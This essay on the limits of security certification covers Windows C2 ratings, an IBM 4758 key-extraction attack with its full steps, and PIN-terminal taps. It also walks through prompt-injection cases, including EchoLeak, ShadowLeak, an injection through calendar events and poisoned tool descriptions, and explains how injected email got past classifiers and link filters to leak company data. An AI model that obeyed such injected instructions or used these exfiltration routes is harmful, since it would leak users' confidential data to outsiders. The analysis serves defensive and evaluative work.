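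Jarvis mainly argued that nobody had claimed the profile was enough for a computer on the internet. The profile's requirements came from the C2 class of the "Orange Book", an American defence standard of 1985. The security target was public and set out what Microsoft claimed and how the product met each claim. Jarvis also argued that buyers who compared products by assurance level alone were misusing the framework. Redmond Channel Partner defended the certificate similarly, describing Windows 2000 as "securable" rather than secure.

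Shapiro had already conceded part of this in the article, calling the profile the most complete one then standardised for operating systems and saying that commercial Unix-like systems, including Linux, were no better. Jarvis thought there was a stricter profile that required mandatory access controls, which are rules the system enforces and users cannot relax, even for their own files. Windows could not meet that profile, but Jarvis believed that internet-connected computers needed exactly those controls.

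The defence is right that the certificate was accurate and that a careful reader could find its limits. It is less convincing on whether publishing those limits was enough. The security target was 121 pages long, while the press material was short and referred to real-world scenarios. Jarvis also mentions an American policy of January 2000 that required Common Criteria evaluation for products handling national security information. A purchasing officer under such a rule has to confirm that a certificate exists, but can do so without learning which attackers the evaluators assumed.

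### Windows NT without its floppy drives

Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* gives Windows NT, an earlier Microsoft system, as an example of a product evaluated in an unrealistically stripped-down form. They write that the evaluation covered diskless workstations, useful only as terminals for other computers. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reports that the NSA's evaluation centre rated Windows NT at C2 on two Compaq computers whose floppy drives had been disabled. "Diskless" may therefore be an exaggeration, but disabling the floppy drives still mattered a great deal.

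At a conference in Washington that spring, the security consultant Robert Wainright interrupted the normal start-up of a Windows NT PC and booted it from a floppy disk. Wainright then used commercial utilities to read, copy and delete protected files on the hard drive. Because Windows never ran, it could not block access or record the intrusion, both of which a C2 system was supposed to do.

The NSA told reporters that no operating system could earn a C2 rating unless the system and its hardware prevented people from starting the computer from a floppy disk. Kenneth Moss, who led Microsoft's certification team, explained the apparent contradiction by pointing to the disabled floppy drives. He said the NSA tended to treat the floppy attack as a physical security issue, and that administrators had to restrict access to the drive, the power switch and the case. Security experts replied that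 users rarely took such precautions.

The rating soon influenced a large purchase. The Defense Information Systems Agency planned to put Windows NT on every system connected to a network of 6,500 nodes, and had hired a contractor, I-NET, for an independent review. I-NET reported on 16 June 1995 that the floppy attack left Windows NT unable to provide the required C2 features. The NSA issued its rating, which excluded that attack, on 31 July. The agency's chief information officer, who approved the installations, relied on the rating and was unaware of I-NET's conclusions. The officer told reporters that the agency looked to the NSA for authority on these matters.

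Boundaries can also shrink for innocent reasons. Microsoft explains in an archived support note, *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT*, that it left out some components to save time and reduce the NSA's workload, not because they would have failed.

The later evaluation of Windows NT 4.0 was broader. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) reports that it covered servers and workstations in six roles, both networked and stand-alone, so the "diskless" description cannot apply to it. But the conditions were still demanding. Microsoft (1998) told administrators to match the evaluated configuration exactly. Workstations could start only from the fixed disk, an improvement that explicitly countered the floppy attack. Network cables that left the secure building had to be optical fibre, and only one basic video driver was allowed. Administrators were also told not to install Microsoft's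 web server, so a company that used its server to publish web pages had left the evaluated configuration.

### The IBM 4758 and its banking software

Some banks calculated each customer's PIN by encrypting the account number under a secret "PIN derivation key". A thief with that key could work out the PIN for any account, make a fake card and withdraw money from a cash machine. Banks therefore kept such keys in special devices that used them without revealing them.

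The IBM 4758, a card that plugs into a larger computer, was one of these. It was the first device to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the American government standard for cryptographic equipment. According to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, its protective sheet contained four overlapping conducting patterns, so anyone cutting through it would probably break a circuit and cause the device to erase its keys. Sensors detected cold and radiation, which attackers can use to make memory chips retain their contents. Metal shielding and a power filter reduced signals that might reveal what the processor was doing. The researchers knew of no successful physical attack.

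The device's software had four layers. In its security policy for the evaluation, IBM (1998) submitted only the hardware and layers 0 and 1, which start the device and control what else it may load. The operating system and the application, layers 2 and 3, came later. The policy's diagram gives the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), IBM's banking software, as an example of layer 3. NIST's official listing, *Certificate #35*, includes "Miniboot Layers 0 and 1" in the product name.

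IBM had a sensible reason for this boundary. Customers could use the same card for banking, postal meters or selling digital media, and developers could later have their own applications evaluated on top of an approved platform. But a bank couldn't do any banking work without the CCA, which enforced the rules about who could do what with a key.

The most important rule was that no one person should be able to learn a sensitive key. When a bank sent a new key to a branch, the central device produced two parts, and a different officer carried each one. At the branch, both officers typed in their parts and the 4758 combined them with XOR, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. Neither part alone reveals anything about the key. But an officer could alter the final key in a known way by changing the part they typed.

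### How the key-splitting attack works

The attack uses a peculiarity of triple DES, the cipher that protected the keys. Ordinary DES has a 56-bit key, which gives 2^56 possibilities, about 72 million billion. The banking version of triple DES has a 112-bit key made of two such halves, L and R. It encrypts a message P in three operations:

C = E_L(D_R(E_L(P)))

Here E means DES encryption and D means decryption. If both halves of the key equal K, the decryption cancels the first encryption and only E_K(P) remains. This lets new equipment work with old single-DES systems, but a 112-bit key with identical halves is only as strong as a 56-bit key.

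Bond (2001), in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*, found that the CCA did not bind the two halves of a key together. A user could take the left half of one encrypted key and the right half of another, and the device would accept the combination. Bond's original plan required three separate sessions with the device, with long searches between them. Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, reduced this to a single session. It works as follows:

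1. The attacker creates a 56-bit data key without knowing its value, then uses the command for combining key parts to XOR it with every number from 0 to 16,383. This gives 2^14 keys whose values are unknown but whose differences are known. The device encrypts a block of zeros under each, and the attacker saves the results.
2. The attacker creates an unknown exporter key with identical halves and makes 16,384 related versions in the same way. An exporter key encrypts other keys so that they can leave the device, and the CCA doesn't let it encrypt chosen data such as zeros. The attacker therefore exports one of the data keys from step 1 under each version and saves those results too.
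3. The CCA's rules forbid exporting a full-strength key under an exporter key with identical halves. To get around them, the attacker joins the left half of one related exporter key to the right half of another. The halves now differ, so the device treats the result as a proper 112-bit key.
4. The attacker exports the bank's valuable keys under this new key and leaves with the encrypted copies.
5. Away from the bank, a small machine encrypts zeros under one 56-bit key after another and compares each output with all the results from step 1. A single match reveals one data key, and the known differences then reveal the rest.
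6. The machine repeats the search on the results from step 2, this time encrypting the data key that is now known. One match reveals all the exporter keys, including both halves of the key made in step 3, and the attacker can decrypt everything taken from the bank.

The search is fast because the attacker needs to find only one of the 16,384 keys, and any of them will do. Clayton and Bond used a $995 circuit board that tested 33.33 million keys a second. Finding one particular DES key at that speed would take 34.6 years on average. With 2^14 targets, each attempt succeeds with probability 2^14/2^56, or 2^-42. The chance of finding nothing after r attempts is about e^(-r/2^42), which falls to one half after roughly 3 trillion attempts, or 25.4 hours. Two searches should therefore take about 51 hours. Trying every 112-bit key would take 2^56 times as long as trying every 56-bit key.

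The researchers ran the full attack twice in 2001. The two searches took 22 hours 12 minutes and 4 hours 57 minutes in the first run, and 19 hours 12 minutes and 12 hours 37 minutes in the second. According to the University of Cambridge summary, the attacker also needed about 20 minutes alone with the device and one employee's permission to combine key parts. The attack didn't require drilling into the card or freezing it, so the tamper sensors had nothing to detect.

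### IBM's reply

IBM replied that the method assumed a trusted insider who could run programs of their choosing and copy information out of the system. It said that standard banking precautions would stop such a person and that the FIPS certification "remains unaffected". The University of Cambridge researchers, who published the reply, agreed about the certification. They still admired the hardware after breaking the CCA, the banking software that ran on it, but they objected to the marketing. In their view, it hid the software's lack of validation from all but very knowledgeable buyers. An IBM brochure for later models, for example, mentions the FIPS certification in one paragraph and the CCA in the next. Anderson and Fuloria write that most customers had not known the certificate covered only the hardware.

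IBM's point about insiders is weaker than it looks, because the purpose of splitting keys between two officers was to protect the bank from one dishonest employee. If the bank must rely on other precautions to stop that employee from misusing the device, it is itself providing the protection it bought the device for. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, make the related point that the evaluation omitted the software that enforced the security properties banks cared about.

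A wider boundary might have only partly prevented the attack. When IBM examined the CCA afterwards, it found a programming error that made step 3 unnecessary. Contrary to its specification, the software allowed a full-strength key to be exported under a key with identical halves. A laboratory could have found that error by testing the rule. But the failure to bind key halves together was a design fault, and evaluators who only compared the program with its specification might have approved it. IBM released a corrected version of the CCA in February 2002, three months after the researchers made the attack public.

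### A mock security target for the office assistant

A vendor could exclude indirect prompt injection from an evaluation of the office assistant in much the same way. The security target below is invented, but its assumptions follow the pattern of those in the Windows 2000 target. The labels T, A, OE and F mark threats, assumptions, objectives for the environment and functional requirements.

| Element | Text |
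|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | Office Assistant 1.0: the language model, the developer's instructions and the harness |
| Operational environment | Mail server, company files, web pages, connected tools and their suppliers |
| Assets | Employees' mail, company files and the ability to send messages |
| T.USER | An employee types prompts to obtain files that the employee has no right to read |
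| T.NETWORK | An outsider intercepts traffic between the assistant and the mail server |
| A.CONTENT | Retrieved content is trustworthy |
| A.ADMIN | Competent administrators connect only tools that they trust |
| OE.MAIL | The mail system removes malicious content before the assistant retrieves a message |
| F.ACCESS | The harness runs a tool call only if the employee has permission for that action |
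| F.ENCRYPT | The harness encrypts all traffic with the mail server |

Now a stranger sends the acquisition email from the earlier example, and the employee asks for the morning summary. The model requests a mailbox search and an outgoing message. Under F.ACCESS, the harness checks whether the employee may search the mailbox and send mail. The employee may do both, so the harness runs both calls, over an encrypted connection as F.ENCRYPT requires. The confidential messages reach the stranger even though the product has met every functional requirement in its security target.

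The laboratory would never have tried this attack, because neither threat describes a stranger who writes to the assistant, and under A.CONTENT the evaluators must assume that no such message exists. They would try to steal files with typed prompts, inspect the encryption and, if they found no problems, record a pass in a report that contained no false statements.

An alert evaluator should object to A.CONTENT, because an assistant that reads incoming mail reads text from strangers. Common Criteria allows that objection. But the vendor could delete A.CONTENT and rely on OE.MAIL, which looks much more reasonable because companies do run mail filters. The filter would then have to detect every sentence that might mislead this particular model, and the evaluators wouldn't check whether any filter can do so.

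The vendor could also add the threat to the security target as T.INJECT, a stranger who places instructions in retrieved text, but reduce the target of evaluation to the language model. The laboratory then pastes the malicious email into a prompt and asks for a summary. The prompt doesn't describe a mail tool, so the model can't request an outgoing message, and there is no harness to send one. Whether the model summarises the email correctly or includes an odd sentence about forwarding messages, the laboratory records no leak, because its test offered no way to leak anything. The content-safety tests described earlier use the same narrow boundary, though for a different purpose.

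This second version resembles the IBM 4758 case more than the Windows 2000 case. The laboratory examines one component carefully, but the parts that turn its output into an action are outside the evaluation boundary. The gap is also harder for a buyer to notice, because the list of threats now includes "indirect prompt injection". The buyer would have to compare that list with the boundary and realise that a model without tools cannot forward mail.

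### A calendar invitation outside the threat model

Something close to these exclusions has already appeared in practice. In *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (February 2026), the security company LayerX described an attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's desktop assistant to other software through the MCP tool protocol. The attacker needs only a calendar event containing instructions. The user later gives the assistant a vague request to check recent events and "take care of it". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Claude treated this request as permission to carry out the event's instructions, which could let the attacker run any program on the user's computer.

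LayerX rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10 and reported it to Anthropic. Anthropic declined to act at the time. It replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" and described the MCP integration as a local development tool.

CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the facts, but people disagreed about who was responsible. Some thought AI vendors should ship products that are secure from the start, and others thought a customer's head of security should adjust the settings to suit the business. The second position amounts to A.ADMIN in the mock security target, because it treats the product as safe if competent people choose its tools and permissions well.

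Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles that in the older cases, but no laboratory had certified the extensions against a security target that left out calendar events, so this was not a failure of certification. Anthropic used its threat model to decide what to fix, whereas Microsoft and IBM had used theirs to define what evaluators would examine. Still, the same threat model could easily become the first draft of a security target. A vendor that considers injected calendar events out of scope when a researcher reports them has little reason to include them when it hires a laboratory. Under AIUC-1, for example, the vendor chooses which tools and data flows to put forward.

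Anthropic's position also has some merit. LayerX itself writes that the attack works "under specific conditions". The user must have installed an extension that can run commands, connected a calendar and given an open-ended instruction. A tool that runs commands with full privileges is risky whoever supplies it, and a developer working alone on a test machine may accept that risk knowingly. The exclusion is harder to defend when the user is an office worker who wants help with a crowded calendar, as in LayerX's demonstration.

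The AI case is worse than the older ones because the attacker needs less access. Bond's attack needed an employee with access to the device and permission to combine key parts, and the floppy attack needed someone in the room. But anyone who can get an event into the user's calendar can attempt the attack on the extensions.

A diligent buyer could also meet the older assumptions. A ministry could lock up its floppy drives, and a bank could supervise the person using the 4758. But a company cannot make every outside calendar invitation trustworthy. It also cannot count on the model to tell content from instructions, as Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro points out in The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*. The company could reduce the risk by disconnecting the calendar, removing the extension that runs commands, or requiring a person to approve each command, but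 each of these takes away some of the convenience that leads people to install an assistant.

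## Attacks through the connections between approved parts

The attack on Claude Desktop Extensions needed both a calendar connector and an extension that runs commands. Testing each one alone would have shown the connector reading events correctly and the extension running the commands it received. Connecting them created the danger, because text written by a stranger could then be run as a command.

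A system can fail like this even if every part meets its own requirements, because those requirements usually rest on assumptions about the other parts. The designer of one part may assume that incoming data is harmless, or that outgoing data stays secret in transit. If no other part is required to make that assumption true, the system has a gap that nobody is responsible for, and testing each part separately may never reveal it. British PIN terminals had such a gap in 2008, and Microsoft's office assistant had one in 2025.

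### What the PIN terminals protected

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) describes attacks on two of the most widely used PIN terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Visa had approved both, and the Ingenico was also labelled "Common Criteria evaluated". The researchers bought two of each online for under $20 apiece.

To pay, a customer puts a bank card into the terminal and types a PIN. The terminal passes the PIN to the chip on the card, which checks it. The chip also sends the terminal the card's details, including a copy of the data on its magnetic strip, which banks kept for compatibility with older equipment. On British cards at the time, the PIN and the card's details crossed the card's data line unencrypted. A thief who recorded them could write the details onto a blank magnetic card and use the stolen PIN to withdraw money abroad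 or at a British cash machine that still accepted magnetic strips.

Most of the terminals' elaborate protection guarded something else. Opening the Ingenico's case released an alarm switch. One layer of its circuit board was a sensor mesh that detected drilling from behind, and four contacts raised an alarm if anyone removed the keypad panel. Each contact was surrounded by a ring connected to the battery, presumably to stop an attacker from bridging it with a conductive liquid. The processing module sat in hard resin inside another mesh. The Dione had no drilling sensors, but its maker had sealed the case ultrasonically and set the processor and keypad together in resin, which made keystrokes hard to capture.

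According to Drimer and colleagues, these measures mostly worked as intended. They protected the stored cryptographic keys, which were the banks' and merchants' secrets, fairly well. But the customer's PIN had to travel to the card along a data line that was much less protected.

### Reading the PIN with a paperclip

The back of the Ingenico had a compartment where shops could insert small expansion cards. Its designers hadn't meant it to be tamper-proof, and a customer holding the terminal could not see inside it. The sensor mesh prevented drilling from there into the circuit board, but the board already had millimetre-wide holes, one of which carried the payment card's data signal. The researchers touched that hole with a bent paperclip pushed through a gap in the compartment wall. This left no mark on the outside, and the compartment had room for a small recorder.

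The Dione had no such compartment, so the researchers drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and inserted a 4 cm needle into a connector that carried the same signal. In a shop, where the terminal stands on a mount, a thin wire could run from the needle to a recorder under the counter. One transaction takes about a kilobyte, so even a small memory could hold thousands.

They also repeated the Ingenico attack for the BBC programme *Newsnight*. In a London shop, with the owner's consent, they tapped a terminal and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off its tamper detection.

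Under Visa's rules, a terminal passed if defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or if inserting a PIN-stealing bug would cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours or trigger detection. Neither terminal met any of these conditions. With some practice, attaching the tap took minutes. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson put the cost of the recording equipment at a couple of hundred pounds, about $400 at the time. That price leaves out the labour of an attacker with some experience in digital design, but even a generous allowance for it would not bring the total near $25,000.

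A shim would need even less access. It is a very thin, flexible circuit board that sits in the card slot between the reader and the card's contacts and transmits the data passing between them to a nearby receiver. A criminal posing as a customer could insert it without opening the terminal or involving the staff. The researchers had not built one, but they saw no reason why it would fail, and they found it hard to imagine a defence that would fit into a small, cheap terminal.

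APACS, the British banks' trade association, replied that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. The *Newsnight* demonstration is good evidence against the first point. The second may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether the terminals met Visa's conditions. Criminals were already tampering with terminals, though not necessarily by the researchers' method. In 2006, Shell stopped using chip-and-PIN terminals at its British fuel stations for some months after a fraud involving tampered terminals.

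### The choices that exposed the PIN

For a paperclip to be enough, several organisations had to make choices that fitted together badly:

- EMV, the international standard for chip cards, let banks choose whether to encrypt the PIN on its way to the card. British banks chose cheaper cards that could not do the necessary calculations. Drimer and colleagues estimate the saving at perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts.
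- Card issuers put an exact copy of the magnetic-strip data on the chip. In 2002, Visa had proposed giving the chip a different security code, so that data read from it would not make a valid strip. APACS said that this was mandatory from January 2008, but the researchers still found new cards without it that February.
- Banks continued to accept magnetic-strip transactions, partly so that their customers could use their cards abroad.
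- Terminal makers left the data line within reach of a hole or a connector.

A hole in the circuit board would have mattered less if the line had carried an encrypted PIN. A stolen PIN would have been less useful if nobody could make a working card from the data on the chip. Each organisation could therefore consider its own choice acceptable and rely on another organisation to make up for it.

None of them could easily see the whole system. The core EMV specifications ran to 726 pages, the testing documents to another 2,126, and Visa added 810 pages of its own. Many decisions that affected security appeared only in individual banks' confidential papers. An industry insider who had worked on a closely related product told the researchers that its modules met or exceeded the industry's best practice, but that the designers had no guidance on how their module fitted into the overall security.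 This is one person's account of one product, though it fits what the researchers found inside the terminals. To give designers that guidance, the researchers proposed a short document describing the whole architecture.

The terminals are only partly an example of failure by composition. They were required to resist PIN taps as complete products and did not, so a competent laboratory should have failed them. But the shim suggests that no small, cheap terminal could have passed an honest test. The rules required terminal makers to physically protect a connection that only the card issuers could protect properly, by paying for cards that supported encryption.

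### Taps that change the message

Encryption would have stopped the paperclip from capturing the PIN, but not every attack on the same wire. At the start of a transaction, the card sends the terminal a list of the ways it can verify the customer, including whether it accepts an encrypted PIN. On eight of the fifteen cards the researchers examined, the issuer had not signed this list, so the terminal could not detect a change to it. An attacker could change one bit so that the terminal treated the card as unable to decrypt a PIN and sent the PIN unencrypted.

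Signing the list would help, but a more sophisticated device could get around that too. It could first pose as a different card with a valid list that permits unencrypted PINs. After the customer typed the PIN, the device would restart the transaction with the real card, and the customer would probably notice at most a brief error.

The researchers described these attacks but did not report carrying them out. The attacks are active taps, which alter or replace the data on the wire, whereas the paperclip was a passive tap that only picked up the data. All the specifications the researchers examined appeared to cover only passive taps. A laboratory following those specifications could have approved a terminal and a card that both supported encryption without checking whether someone between the two could switch it off.

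### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a real product much like the office assistant in the examples so far. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the company material that the employee is allowed to read, including mail, files and chat messages, and gives the relevant passages to a language model. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can send them mail. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data without the employee clicking on anything. The group named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

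*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack. The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect injected instructions. The researchers worded the instructions as if they were meant for the employee who received the email and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through.

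Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. It would retrieve an email about one subject only when the employee asked about something similar, so the researchers wrote a long message divided into sections on common office topics, such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in each. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various subjects.

By then the model had the email and the company's material in the same text. The instructions were to pick out the most sensitive information there and include it in a web address. Ravia calls this a "scope violation", because text from outside the company causes the model to use data from inside it. Ravia compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to fetch data that the first cannot reach.

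The data still had to leave the company. Copilot's answers can contain links and pictures, and a browser automatically fetches a picture from whatever address the answer gives. If the address contains a secret, the server at that address receives it. Microsoft knew about this route, so a filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. But Copilot's notation has more than one way to write links and pictures, and the filter missed some.

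As a further safeguard, the browser let Copilot's page load pictures only from a list of approved sites. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service would fetch content from any web address included in a request. The browser therefore sent its request to Teams, which passed the secret on to the attacker. The attacker had also written in the email that Copilot should never mention it, so Copilot's answer did not list the email as a source.

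### What researchers demonstrated and Microsoft fixed

Aim Labs demonstrated the whole chain against the real product. Its parent company sold security for AI applications, and Ravia's account recommends the company's guardrails, so Aim Labs had a reason to make the flaw sound serious. But Microsoft also rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

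The record published by GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, shows where the two scores differ. Microsoft recorded a small effect on data integrity and an effect on resources beyond the vulnerable component's control. The American database recorded neither effect. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether the damage stayed inside one component.

There is no evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. In the same record, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none", and Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers had been affected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025. The company made the flaw public on 11 June. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers did not need to install anything, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*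 notes.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw, found in Copilot in February 2024, in which an email caused the assistant to search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim Labs reported a version that needed no click.

### Which parts of Copilot failed

Of the seven parts involved in EchoLeak, four did what their designers intended.

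| Part | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mail system | Deliver mail from outside | Worked as designed |
| Injection classifier | Detect injected instructions | Missed the email |
| Search | Find relevant material that the employee may read | Worked as designed |
| Language model | Answer the employee's question | Followed the email's instructions |
| Link filter | Remove outside links and pictures | Missed some ways of writing them |
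| Browser's list of sites | Load pictures only from approved sites | Worked as designed |
| Teams service | Fetch content from a requested address | Worked as designed |

The link filter had an ordinary bug that a laboratory could have found by testing the filter alone against every permitted way of writing a link, and fixing it would have broken this particular chain. The browser's list and the Teams service are harder to assess separately, because a tester would see the browser correctly refuse the attacker's server and the Teams service correctly fetch a web page. The tester would find the problem only by asking what an approved site will do with the requests it receives.

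It is less clear whether the classifier failed its requirements. Microsoft (2025), describing its defences against indirect prompt injection, distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack cannot succeed, from probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. It classes its injection classifiers as probabilistic. A classifier that stops 99 percent of the injected messages in a test might meet a reasonable specification and still let through a message that causes serious harm. The rest of the system therefore has to be safe when the classifier misses something, and testing the classifier alone cannot show whether it is.

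Copilot's permissions also worked, in a narrow sense. Microsoft points out that Copilot can reach only what the user may already read, so instructions injected through an email cannot make it open files the user has no access to. This limits the damage, but a finance director's Copilot can still read whatever the director can. Microsoft also requires a person to approve actions such as sending an email, but a browser loads images without approval, and the request for an image can carry the same information as an email.

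### The certificate Copilot held

Copilot had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while Microsoft was still fixing the flaw that Aim Labs had reported. Microsoft announced the certificate on 25 March, about two months after the report, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025). Mastermind, an accredited certification body, issued it. According to Bell, the certificate confirms that an independent third party validated how Microsoft applies its framework for managing the risks of developing and running Copilot.

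An audit of a management system does not have to include an attack on the product, and neither Bell nor Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* mentions one. The certificate was therefore not evidence that anyone had tested the path from an outside email to the browser. The auditors may still have asked how Microsoft assesses the risk of prompt injection. The detailed audit report is on Microsoft's Service Trust Portal.

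Microsoft also hired an outside firm, Casaba Security, to test nine versions of Copilot across its office products for the ten risks to language-model applications listed by OWASP, a security non-profit. Prompt injection is first on the 2025 list. Microsoft says it promptly resolved what Casaba found, but gives no date for the test, so it may have come before or after EchoLeak. Either way, Microsoft did not treat the ISO certificate as a substitute for testing the product against attacks.

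Copilot later passed its second annual audit with no non-conformities, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*. The audit covered areas including governance, risk assessment, human oversight and supplier management. A company with a good process for receiving reports and fixing flaws can still ship a flawed product. Microsoft's 2026 advisory *CVE-2026-42824* describes another flaw, since fixed, that could have let an outsider obtain information through Copilot.

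### Connected tools and their descriptions

EchoLeak depended on details of Microsoft's software, but a similar attack worked against a different product within months. ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent could read the user's mail and browse the web, and a research assistant might reasonably need to do both. An attacker sent an email with visually hidden instructions to find sensitive information in the inbox and then visit a web address containing that information. The agent could therefore get the information through the mail connector and leak it through the browsing tool.

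The agent browsed from the provider's servers, so the request might not appear in the user's browser records or the employer's network monitoring, even if the employer inspected all traffic leaving its offices. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, this was a demonstration, not evidence of an attack on the public.

Willison (2025), a software developer who collects such cases, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A buyer can check for it without knowing how any one attack works. An agent that has two of the three may be safe from this kind of theft until somebody connects a tool that supplies the third. The earlier test results would then be accurate only for the agent without that tool.

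The malicious text can also come from a tool's description. Suppose a company adds a weather tool to its office assistant, and the tool's description requires every request to include the user's latest emails for "better results". The model may then copy emails into its next request for a forecast, even though the mail connector isn't malicious and the employee has asked only about the weather. Testing the weather tool with a city name would show only that it returns the right forecast.

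Reading a tool's description before approving it helps only if the tool stays the same afterward. Microsoft (2025) warned in a post for developers that a tool can change after the user has approved it and then leak or manipulate data.

A legitimate tool can also deliver hostile text, as researchers at the security company Cato showed with Atlassian's software for handling support requests, in a case Willison also records. An outsider files a support ticket containing injected instructions, and an employee then uses an AI function connected through MCP to handle it. The ticket system has to accept text from outsiders to do its job, and the AI function passes that text to a model acting on the employee's behalf.

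Chu describes the common pattern as harm from combining authorised actions rather than from any single action. Chu also divides an agent into seven layers, such as memory, tools and coordination with other agents, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. But a control can block an attack's effect without recognising the attack, so each layer doesn't necessarily need its own perfect detector. Leaving the Teams service off the browser's list would have stopped this version of EchoLeak, however the email was worded.

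### Encrypting a wire and reading a message

The PIN terminals and Copilot both failed at a connection, but the same repair won't work for both. The card's data line only had to carry a PIN from the terminal to the chip, and nothing along the way needed to read it, so encryption could hide the PIN from an eavesdropper without making the card less useful.

Encrypting mail would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attacker wrote one of the messages and the model had to read that message to summarise it. Microsoft already encrypts the data it sends to Copilot's model, but the attacker did not intercept that data. Checking who sent the email would not solve the problem either, since a sales department needs an office assistant that reads email from outsiders.

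The active tap on the PIN terminal resembles EchoLeak more closely than the paperclip does. In both, the attacker supplies information that changes what the system does next. But the terminal needs to accept only a few kinds of message in a fixed format, and the card issuer can sign the list of verification methods, whereas an email can contain any sentence in any language. The same sentence may be a legitimate request to an employee and an attack on the employee's AI assistant, which is how the EchoLeak email got past the classifier.

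Microsoft's Spotlighting defence marks outside text before the model receives it, and the developer instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked part. In one version, software converts the text into base64, an encoding that looks like a string of random characters, so that the model can tell exactly where the outside text begins and ends. This resembles encryption, but the model has to decode the text to do its job and may then follow instructions in it. Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence.

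Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of current language models and treats detecting it with certainty as an open research problem. It therefore tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm, for example by restricting which data the model can reach, blocking known ways of sending data out and asking the user to approve certain actions. Ordinary software can enforce some of these limits. A rule about which addresses a browser may contact, for instance, holds whatever the model has read.

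Such rules protect only against the exits they list. Microsoft had blocked the obvious ones before EchoLeak, but the researchers found one that ran through an approved Microsoft service. In 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in a web-fetching tool that Anthropic had designed to prevent such leaks. Some exits are also hard to recognise. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who can see whether an agent has used a particular tool. Injected instructions could make the agent use the tool only if the answer to some question is yes, which leaks one bit at a time.

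Blocking every route by which data could leave the company would still leave the employee exposed to a false answer. An email with injected instructions could make the assistant's summary give the wrong account number for a supplier, and the employee might then send the payment to that account.

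## Tests for known attacks and attackers who find new ones

A laboratory can test a whole product, including its connections, and still miss an attack because it looked only for known ones. This happened with high-security door locks. In a pin lock, a row of spring-loaded pins stops the cylinder from turning. The right key lifts every pin exactly to the shear line, which is the edge of the cylinder. A lock picker lifts the pins with thin tools, which takes skill and patience.

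Bumping is easier. As Anderson and Fuloria describe it, the attacker inserts a cut-down key, applies a slight turning force and taps the key with a soft hammer. The pins bounce up to the shear line and the cylinder turns. Most high-security locks on the market proved easy to open covertly with techniques like this.

Two American standards for these locks, UL 437 and BHMA 156.30, required a lock to resist picking for a set time, but not to resist bumping, vibration or mechanical bypass. Anderson and Fuloria write that vendors had in effect written the standards and tested against threats they could handle fairly easily. They consider the security goal about right, since buyers did want locks that nobody could open covertly. The tests covered only one way of opening a lock covertly. UL, the testing organisation behind the first standard, later set up a task force to rewrite its standards for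 locks, safes, vaults and cash machines.

### How evaluators search for vulnerabilities

Common Criteria is less rigid than the lock standards, because evaluators have to look for weaknesses in the particular product and try to exploit them. These requirements have five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. A product must withstand attackers with basic attack potential at AVA_VAN.2 and attackers with high attack potential at AVA_VAN.5, which many smartcard chips reach.

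For chips, evaluators also have a catalogue of attacks that they must at least consider. It appears in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, and includes cutting into the chip, disturbing it with light or voltage, predicting its random numbers and measuring its emissions. The laboratory and the certification body agree on which attacks suit the product. ENISA does not treat the list as complete, and it encourages laboratories and manufacturers to look for new attacks.

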